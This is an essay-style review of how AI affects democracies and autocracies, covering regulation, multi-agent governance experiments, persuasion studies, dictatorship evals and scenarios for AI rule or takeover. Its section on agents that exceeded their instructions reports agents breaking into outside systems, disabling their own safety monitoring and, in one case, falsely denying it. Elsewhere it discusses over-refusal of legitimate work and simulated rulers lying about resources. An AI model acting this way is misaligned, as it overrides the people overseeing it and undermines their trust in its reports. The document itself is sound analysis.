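The American government has also gained considerable control over which models companies release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licenses. Yet the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. As of October, the government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell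 which models it covered.

Legal writers have criticised the order for different reasons. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is designed to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that it contains the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. A law with published rules that bind both companies and officials could meet both objections. Testing a dangerous model before its release is reasonable, but officials who can block a release without stating their reasons can also punish a company for its politics.

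*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) traces the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to the company's request for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The courts have split, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

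Each side has reason to worry about the other's power. A company that can change the model an army relies on has some control over that army, though no voter chose the company. But a government that can punish suppliers for setting limits will end up with suppliers that don't set any. In China, the law requires companies to meet the state's political demands before they release a model to the public. An American company can refuse its government's demands, sue and sometimes win. This difference between the two countries is real, but smaller than it was a few years ago.

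### Who leads in AI

American companies make the best public models, but the best one that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best downloadable American model was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

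The American lead over China in AI is weak evidence that democracies have an advantage over autocracies, because the two countries differ in much besides politics. American companies have more capital, and American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips since 2022. If democracy were the main cause of the lead, Germany and Japan should also have models close to the best, and they don't. The United States also kept its lead after V-Dem stopped classing it as a liberal democracy.

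The ranking also varies by field. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese companies took the top four places in a US government test of facial recognition, the kind of AI the Chinese government was most eager to buy. A small gap doesn't prove that the follower could lead, because a company can learn a lot from its rivals' published research and from their models' answers.

A lead of a few months in AI may not matter much for governing. A tax office that takes two years to adopt a new system will gain more from buying it promptly than from a slightly better model. The lead would matter far more if a small advantage in AI research could quickly grow into a decisive one, which is the assumption behind most arguments for racing.

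### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

Whichever country leads, its government cannot yet count on AI agents to do only what it tells them. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their agents had exceeded instructions, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and ignored signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

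The incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and disclose only the incidents they notice. Most cases look more like excessive zeal than rebellion. That is some comfort to rulers who fear that AI subordinates might replace them, but an overzealous official can also be dangerous. An agent ordered to collect overdue taxes might open legally protected bank records or switch off the auditing software that slows it down.

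Both political systems would have this problem, so the important question is how soon somebody finds out. The companies published these cases, sometimes months late, and journalists, regulators and courts could then question them. A minister in an autocracy who had promised the ruler an obedient AI police force would have a strong reason to hide the first time it disobeyed.

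## Experiments with AI agents that govern, bargain and persuade

Companies' incident reports show that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but not which rules would make them behave better. To find out, researchers have put groups of agents into small artificial societies and varied the rules.

### Sharing a fishery

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its best-known version, five agents fish from one lake for 12 months. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tonnes, so the lake stays full only if the agents together take no more than half. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in three such scenarios, and the shared resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

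*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that cooperation among AI agents depended heavily on the model. Agents could give points to one another, and each gift doubled in value for the recipient. The half with the most points survived to the next generation, and new agents could learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o did not.

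### Elected leaders and fixed ones

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to the fishery simulation in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. They ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some groups had no leader, some had a fixed leader, and some elected one before each of up to six harvests. Leaders proposed a policy and led the discussion, but could not enforce the policy. The researchers gave the leaders different characters, from altruists to competitors who wanted to do better than everyone else.

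Averaged over all models, groups with elections caught 55% more than groups without leaders and 17% more than groups with fixed leaders. The table shows the average total catch for groups of eight GPT-4o agents, with ten runs for each combination.

| Leadership | Agents told to be honest | Agents allowed to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 118 |
| Fixed leader who cares about the group | 221 | 197 |
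| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 100 |
| Elected, three of four candidates group-minded | 186 | 199 |
| Elected, three of four candidates self-interested | 171 | 122 |

In this experiment, elections helped mainly by keeping out bad leaders. A good fixed leader did at least as well as most elected ones, but under a competitive fixed leader the lake's fish stock usually collapsed after a single harvest. Historically, too, the performance of autocracies has varied more than that of democracies.

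The voters also had an easy task, because every ballot included at least one candidate who cared about the group. When agents could lie and most candidates were self-interested, groups with elections did barely better than groups without leaders, and only one in ten lasted all six harvests. The experiment therefore supports elections mostly where voters have decent candidates or can believe what candidates tell them.

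### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives leaders real power. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles after each of 12 rounds, up to the original amount. In one version, all four are equal. In another, a boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a king also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king also tells the others how much the pool contains, and may lie. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

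| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the kings ruined themselves too. If the other three players took nothing, a king who emptied the pool at once would earn 40 points, while one who took half of it every round would earn 35 points a round, or 420 over the whole game. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah shows surviving to the end, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share.

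The collapses show the damage a short-sighted ruler can do without checks, since the peasants could not remove the king or hide anything from it. A far-sighted king did no such damage. But choosing the right model in advance would have been hard, much as it is hard to choose a good human autocrat. GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, yet its king destroyed the pool in every run.

### Agents that write their own laws

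In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. The study tested eight models, with five runs each. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that got through 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. But this was one of six comparisons, and after correcting for that, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

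In a harder version, the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Only one group in 40 avoided starvation by majority vote. The agents often proposed expelling a member but nearly always voted the proposal down.

When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every expulsion went through and six groups in 40 avoided starvation. This suggests a dictator may have some advantage in an emergency that requires a sacrifice, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Two other changes kept majority voting and worked better. Eleven groups in 40 avoided starvation when the models reasoned longer, and another 11 did when the group started with a shared reserve. The groups that reasoned longer succeeded by shrinking their membership, which Rehm does not count as a failure. With the reserve, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

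The wording of the ballot had a larger effect than any of these changes. When Rehm put the same expulsion rule to a vote in different forms, it passed 8% of the time if the ballot named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would come later. In a legislature of AI agents, whoever wrote the summaries of bills could therefore have more power than the members.

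Agents can also focus too much on procedure. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, asked agents with conflicting goals to share out a budget and write their own constitution. *Building Political Superintelligence*, from his newsletter Free Systems, reports that the constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while the agents got almost nothing done.

### Why a fishery is a poor model of a state

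These games favour pluralistic rules somewhat, but an autocracy could copy most of the useful ones without letting citizens elect the government. For example, its fisheries ministry could let AI agents elect a coordinator.

The results also depend on details of the set-up. Leaderless groups of GPT-4o agents survived every run of Borah's game but no run of Faulkner and colleagues' main game, which had twice as many agents and less predictable regrowth. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) also found that identical agents with identical payoffs produced different outcomes in simulated markets when the rules of exchange changed.

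Language models are also trained on many stories about greedy kings and noble sacrifices, and may be imitating them. Borah tried to limit this by giving the king no name, personality or background. But in Rehm's experiment, changing one sentence of framing raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, which looks more like playing a part than following a settled aim.

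The games last six to 12 rounds, which is too short to test how a system handles succession or decades under one ruler. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that most economic simulations are also small, often with only two agents in a market.

No experiment has yet set a whole pluralistic society against an autocratic one. The closest may be a 2026 study by Payne, described in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). In it, models played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis and sometimes signalled one thing while doing another, but those leaders didn't answer to a parliament or voters. A proper test would need two populations of agents with different constitutions, competing for the same resources over many generations of leaders.

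### AI as a mediator between people

Other experiments use AI to help humans agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for instance 32 of them, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

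The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of a human mediator. This advantage is modest because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. More importantly, groups ended up less divided than they began, and the AI produced statements in seconds, while people took minutes. Its first drafts gave minority opinions proportional weight, and its revisions gave them somewhat more after group members had criticised the drafts.

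Critics doubt that agreement is the right measure. The philosopher Volpe argues that Habermas himself never thought discussion should aim at consensus. In a letter summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood the choices built into it. One such choice is how to combine the rankings. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could adjust this step to give minorities more weight, though a designer could presumably also give them less.

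Either system could use such a mediator. An autocrat could use it to find the least unpopular wording for a decision already made, and could change the weights without telling anyone. In a democracy, an opposition party or a newspaper could run its own mediator on the same opinions and publish how the results differ. Mediation therefore helps pluralistic systems more, but only if outsiders can get the opinions and check the method.

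### AI delegates

Most people won't spend 15 minutes on every public question, so researchers have also tried sending agents in their place. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public website on which 159 agents debated on behalf of their users. When agents wrote opinions from a stored profile, the opinions in a debate had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 would mean practically identical). When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, the average was 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles began with the same phrase, and longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that a million delegates might mostly repeat one model's view, like jurors in Condorcet's theorem who all follow the same source.

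AI delegates also often vote differently from how their users would. In a class described in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, 30 Stanford students trained agents to vote on ten shareholder proposals. The agents matched their users' earlier votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Two agents matched all ten votes, after their users had asked for harder questions or told the AI to argue with them. Larger studies report better results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that specially trained models were right 70% to 77% of the time when predicting which of two policies a person preferred. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received the policy views of 6,022 German voters and recommended a party to each. Its recommendation matched an expert model's for just under 70% of them.

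Whether AI delegates are accurate enough depends on whether their errors favour one side. Suppose 52% of voters support a proposal. If every delegate has a 75% chance of voting as its user would, the proposal gets 51% of the vote on average and passes. If delegates vote correctly for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, it gets 46% and fails, although overall accuracy is almost the same. Such one-sided errors are a real risk. Free Systems found that models in Japan steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because they could read the party's website but not much of the established press.

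Other people can exploit AI delegates too. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall built a voting adviser that agreed with a leading professional adviser on over 90% of 35 shareholder proposals. He then found that rewording a proposal could reverse the AI's recommendation. Campaigns would soon learn to word proposals to sway these delegates.

The Stanford students' delegates also bargained badly when the class put them into a mock legislature with tokens to trade for votes. Many bribed agents that were already on their side, and one voted against its user's wishes on every proposal. The exercise may understate what agents can do, because the tokens were worth nothing, whereas real legislators bargain with careers and money at stake.

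Good AI delegates would mostly help pluralistic systems, because they give busy people a way to watch their representatives. An autocrat has little use for millions of loyal advocates, but would find their predictions of how people would vote very useful for identifying opponents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that a government could use the same infrastructure for monitoring and control.

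### Political persuasion

Pluralistic and autocratic governments would both like to change how people vote, and the largest trials suggest that AI can do it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, then compared their opinions with those of a control group.

Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to fill its replies with facts and evidence made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training for persuasion also made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so developers outside frontier laboratories can build persuasive chatbots too.

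The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to pack in information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims did not seem to make the model more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up had no such effect. More likely, a model that must produce many facts quickly gets more of them wrong.

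In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to ten points. However, participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and most voters would probably end the conversation.

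Persuasive chatbots are equally available to both systems but would affect them differently. In a free campaign, rival chatbots would partly offset each other's influence, and each side would have a reason to expose the other's false claims. An autocrat can ban rival chatbots and leave the official one's false claims uncorrected. He can also use chatbots to persuade foreign voters, while a national firewall makes it hard for foreigners to reach his own citizens. AI persuasion therefore seems to favor autocracies, at least until their citizens stop believing the official chatbot.

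Companies can make their models refuse some requests to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request to do so. But ordinary political propaganda is much harder to identify, because it resembles legitimate campaigning.

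### Would the models help a dictator?

A model whose outputs oppose dictatorship might be a poor tool for dictators. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from the United States, China, Russia and the EU, first with questionnaires that psychologists designed to measure authoritarian attitudes in people, then with realistic writing tasks about politics. All the models gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers on the questionnaires but far fewer in the writing tasks, where two of the Russian models had rates of only 1% and 2%.

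A model's country of origin did not predict its answers. When models could answer the questionnaires in their own words, Russian models had both the lowest rate (15%) and the highest (79%), though the margins of error were wide. The tests were all in English, which may hide some differences. *Testing the Authoritarian Bias of LLMs* (Jin, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) found that questions in Mandarin drew more authoritarian answers.

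These leanings probably matter less than the instructions a model receives. A simple authoritarian instruction from the operator made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian, so a dictator would not need to find a model that already leaned that way.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether models help with specific abuses of power. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 tasks, such as building a system to identify protesters or designing a court reform that would quietly end judges' independence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. But all five complied almost every time when asked for routine changes to software that plainly served a repressive purpose, and such changes would make up much of the work of a surveillance state.

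Companies can train models to do better on this test. According to Free Systems, Anthropic now uses it in training, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on earlier versions. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, reports that among 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

Refusals like these could slow down an elected leader who tried to seize power with commercial AI, much as uncooperative officials have done. They would do little to constrain an established autocracy, which can choose a model that complies or train its own. In a democracy, they could also block legitimate work, because a request to score citizens' use of public services could come from an honest welfare office or a secret police force, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them. Hall also warns that no refusal will stop the head of an AI company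 or a powerful official who can get the model changed.

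## Scenarios for states made up of humans and AIs

A model that refuses a dictator's orders protects people only until someone replaces it with one that obeys. Who can replace it depends on how the state divides power between humans and AI systems. Writers have imagined many mixed polities, in which both humans and AIs take part in governing, and most resemble one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who rules | Who can remove the rulers |
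|---|---|---|
| A human autocrat with AI staff | One person or a small group | Perhaps only the AI staff, or engineers who can retrain them |
| An AI ruler | One AI, or many copies of it | Anyone who can still switch it off or retrain it |
| Citizens each served by their own AI | Elected humans | Human voters |
| AIs as members with rights and votes | Elected humans or AIs | Human and AI voters together |
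| Many rival AIs with no dominant one | Nobody alone; the strongest AIs and their owners bargain | An alliance of rivals |

### Rule by one person or one AI

Many people fear that a race to superintelligence would produce a human autocrat with AI staff, an outcome hardly anyone recommends. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if nothing could restrain the few people who controlled the system, the best remaining hope would be enlightened despotism. Better technical control would not remove this danger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that misuse may become more likely as AI becomes more obedient. An AI that reliably obeys is more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

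The idea of an AI ruler attracts more sympathy. *All Watched Over* (2026) finds a hint of it in an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei suggests, with many doubts, that AIs might one day distribute resources to humans according to what the AIs think makes sense to reward. *All Watched Over* compares this to parents looking after their children and deciding when to punish them, and considers it close to a benevolent dictatorship. It accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but argues that a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process.

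Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* classifies such scenarios using Aristotle's scheme, by how many rule and for whose benefit. An AI that ruled for everyone's benefit would be a philosopher-king, and one that pursued its own ends would be a tyrant. The scheme leaves out whether the subjects could remove the AI, which matters more when nobody can be sure in advance which kind of ruler it will be.

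Goldstein and Salib use an example to show how certain of success a benevolent dictatorship would need to be. In it, a small group of well-meaning people has a 20% chance of seizing power and achieving 50% of the value of the best possible future, while a liberal society would achieve 45% for certain. If failure is worth nothing, the attempt to seize power is worth 10% on average. It would need a 90% chance of success to equal the liberal society. The same arithmetic applies to handing power to an AI.

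A superintelligence could also serve as an adviser that defends its conclusions in public debate but has no power to impose them. It might do the equivalent of millions of years of moral reflection in an hour. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this would have much effect, because people might reject conclusions very different from their own. But the persuasion trials suggest that ordinary chatbots can already shift political opinions. A superintelligent adviser might be able to persuade almost anyone of anything, in which case it would not need formal power to impose its conclusions.

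### An AI for every citizen

*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes between giving everyone an AI and letting a majority decide what one supreme AI should do. The second could be oppressive because the majority could force everyone else to live as it wished.

Dickens sketches a gradual plan for giving everyone an AI. A developer gives all citizens an assistant that falls short of superintelligence. It then builds a slightly better version that is still too weak to defeat all the existing assistants together, gives that to everyone, and repeats the process. If the developer kept a new version for itself, it would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win.

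Dickens gives this plan a 1–10% chance of working and would much prefer a treaty to pause AI development. The plan requires slow progress, so governments would have to monitor chips and be able to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules. A pause would require much the same monitoring and enforcement. The plan also does little to prevent misuse. If attacking is easier than defending, a few people with powerful AI assistants could do enormous damage.

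*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives a more hopeful account of what such assistants could do for their users. Many useful agreements never happen because people can't find one another, negotiate easily or trust one another to keep a promise. Suppose 1,000 households would each pay towards a flood barrier, but only if most of the others did. Their assistants could find the willing households, divide the cost and sign a contract that takes effect once enough have joined. If the assistants could read one another's code, each could check that the others would keep the bargain. Citizens could then cooperate voluntarily to solve some problems that now require government compulsion.

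### AIs with votes

An AI with aims of its own might demand a political say, whereas an assistant that only wants what its user wants has no political claims. Goldstein and Salib think that markets could absorb AIs with their own aims without much trouble. An AI that can own property benefits from keeping contracts and can lose that property in a lawsuit, although courts would need a way to tell one AI from another.

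Elections are harder to extend to AIs. A human voter takes about 18 years to raise, and parents have little control over how their children will vote, whereas a company can copy an AI in moments and adjust its preferences. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters, every registered copy of an AI can vote, and a copy costs $2 to run for long enough to do so. Someone could then buy as many votes as all the humans have for $100 million, which is less than candidates have spent in a single American Senate race.

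The simplest remedy Goldstein and Salib suggest is to deny the vote to AIs that serve a particular person, since they would only give that person extra votes. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone defended property requirements for voters on similar grounds, arguing that the very poor had no will of their own. He was wrong about the poor, which is a reason to be careful with the argument. But his worry about employers and landlords controlling votes was reasonable. The secret ballot later dealt with much of that problem, but it cannot protect an AI whose owner can rewrite its preferences.

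Another remedy is to cap the share of the vote that all AIs hold together. If they have 20 of every 100 votes and always vote as a bloc, they win whenever more than 30 of the 80 human voters (37.5%) vote with them. In general, a bloc with a share *s* of the vote needs more than (0.5 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the human votes.

| AIs' share of the vote | Human support the bloc needs to win | Human support needed to defeat the bloc |
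|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

A bloc of AIs capped at 20% of the vote therefore has far more than 20% of the power to decide an election. In 1964, Lyndon Johnson won 61% of the national vote, the largest share in any American presidential election since 1820. If such a bloc had cast 20% of the vote for his opponent, Barry Goldwater, Goldwater would have won the national vote by about two points.

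The cap also does not stop people from using computing power to gain influence. Suppose two companies each run 10 million AI voters, so each company's AIs have half of the capped 20%. If one company makes another 80 million copies, its AIs will have 18% of the national vote and its rival's only 2%. The law would also have to limit copying, or give each distinct model one vote no matter how many copies were running.

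Breaking up the bloc would help more than lowering the cap. Goldstein and Salib suggest requiring developers to give new AIs randomly varied political views. If AIs with 20% of the vote split 60 to 40, the side most of them prefer needs 47.5% of human votes, compared with 37.5% if the AIs all vote together. If they split evenly, they have no effect on the result. But votes based on randomly assigned views would not reflect what the AIs needed. And AIs with different views on taxes might still vote together on whether their owners could delete them.

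Goldstein and Salib also point to the US Senate, which gives small states more weight than their populations warrant, and to the Bill of Rights, which prevents ordinary majorities from making some decisions. A mixed polity could follow the Senate's example by requiring new laws to win separate majorities among humans and AIs. A bloc of AIs could then stop laws but could not impose any with the support of only 37.5% of humans. The same rule would be dangerous for removing leaders, because AIs could keep in office a president whom 90% of humans wanted to dismiss. Removal should therefore need only a majority of humans, at least until people understand the AIs much better.

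Lawmakers would have to put most of these rules in the constitution, since the first AI majority could otherwise repeal them, but that would also make mistakes hard to fix. Goldstein and Salib admit that the right design depends on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, which nobody knows. Excluding AIs forever might do them a great injustice, and enfranchising them too early might be impossible to reverse. A small AI share that expires after ten years unless human voters renew it would make it possible to correct either mistake.

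### Many rival AIs

Some writers call a world of many rival AIs "AI polytheism", in contrast to the "monotheism" of a single all-powerful one. Its main advantage is that mistakes need not be fatal. If one AI has dangerous aims, the others can contain it, much as most people contain a minority of criminals, and developers can learn from the failure. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that concentrating power in one organisation would attract ruthless people to compete for control of it, and would leave fewer outsiders who could notice if its AI was deceiving everyone.

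The same essay concedes that if there are many rivals, many of them could use biological weapons, and there is a constant risk that one will attempt a takeover. Dickens fears wars between superintelligences, or AIs that threaten to torture others and carry out the threat. Inoue expects a handful of competing AI owners to form an oligarchy and rule for their own benefit.

A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect humans. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept one another in check in the 18th century and still divided up Poland. Competition could also put generous AIs at a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth. The first AI's wealth grows by 10% a year, while the second's grows by 9% because it spends part of its income on humans. After a century, the first will be about two and a half times as rich as the second. A tax on all AIs could remove this disadvantage, but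 only if somebody were strong enough to collect it.

### Checks and balances that include AIs

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and private companies. It does not claim that AIs are conscious or should be legal persons. It counts a system as an actor when others treat its outputs as decisions, have to plan around it and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detector that freezes accounts could meet this test, but a market could not, because it makes no decisions of its own.

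The paper lists ways for each power to check the others. People can refuse to use an AI, the state can ban it or switch it off, and companies can limit its abilities. The design borrows from James Madison, who wanted the American constitution to balance central and local power. Local communities could veto an AI system, and its authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. At the centre, an independent body could demand documents from developers, and the law could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum. The state would also run some of its own AI infrastructure so that it did not depend entirely on companies.

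Most of these measures would be useful even if AI were only a tool. Calling AI a separate power adds something only when its aims differ from its owner's. Madison relied on each branch of government having ambitions of its own. An AI that obeys the company that built it has none, so counting the two separately would hide how much power the company has. The AI's "checks" on the other powers also include misinformation and price manipulation, which are abuses rather than safeguards. An AI could provide a real check if, for example, it audited the tax office's AI systems and answered only to the courts.

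Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposal to liberal democracies because it needs a state that can already divide power. They also warn that committees could multiply and decisions could stall. A country with such checks might therefore be safer for its citizens but slower to act than its rivals. How much this slowness matters depends on how fast AI advances.

### A slow transition

Suppose the strength of the best AI doubles every year, and several developers are six months behind the leader. Each then has about 70% of the leader's strength, so the lead is a modest advantage, and any two of them together are stronger than the leader. If strength doubles every month instead, each has less than 2% of the leader's strength. It would take 64 of them to match the leader, so the same six-month lead could be decisive.

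Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect the slower case. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and rivals can catch up by stealing a model's files or training their own models on its answers. Rivals that feared defeat could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Military strength depends partly on how many drones and other weapons a country has, and the factories that make them take time to build.

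In a slow transition, the advantages pluralistic systems have had in the past would still have time to work. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that if AI improved gradually, a country could gain more from spreading it through the economy than from having the best model. Citizens with their own AIs could spot failing policies, and elections could remove the governments responsible. An autocrat with AI staff could act faster, but would have nobody to stop a bad plan. Neighbours that feared such a state would also have time to form an alliance against it.

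The main danger for pluralistic states in this case is that they might give up their checks to compete. A country whose officials had to approve every response to a cyberattack would lose to one whose AIs responded in seconds. Officials could instead set the rules in advance and review the results afterwards, as courts already do with police officers. But each exception to human approval would make the next one easier to justify, and the state could drift towards government by AI without anyone choosing it.

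### A fast transition

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which change comes much faster. In this view, once AI can do most AI research, a small lead starts to grow by itself, because the leader's better AI also does better research. The leader then uses its AI to design and mass-produce weapons, including drone swarms, cyberweapons and missile defences. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself and shut down their AI programmes permanently.

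This would require AI to overcome nuclear deterrence, which is far from certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that even the fear of losing its deterrent might lead a country to strike first in a crisis.

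If the transition were this fast, most of the five arrangements would be unstable. Dickens's gradual plan works only if the older AIs can together defeat a new one, and a sudden leap would make that impossible. Rival AIs could not form an alliance in time. Whichever country led, the likely result would be a human autocrat with AI staff or an AI ruler. A democracy could avoid this only by dividing control of the leading system before the leap, for example by making the system's most dangerous functions unusable unless both the legislature and a court consented.

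### Should democracies race?

Amodei has made the best-known case that democracies should lead in AI. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes that democracies will become too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage, and will then make their lead in AI last. The optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China a deal in which China accepts limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in its affairs.

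This case holds even if democracies are flawed, because if somebody is going to dominate the world, it is better that the winner has elections and courts. But China's leaders would have little reason to believe the promise. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they would know that the stronger side could break its word once the danger had passed. They would also know that the Soviet government did not survive the first time, in 1991.

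*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argues that this is why racing to build it would be self-defeating. Rivals might attack a country before it finished, the country might lose control of the AI, and if it didn't, the people who controlled the AI might end democracy at home. With an 80% chance of avoiding each of these outcomes, the country would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals who could spy on the project could copy it and keep up, and rivals who couldn't would have more reason to bomb it.

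Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Researchers can also discover that a model is too dangerous to release, but this finding is useless if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

Both papers describe the choice as a game between two countries. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them.

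| View of the race | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

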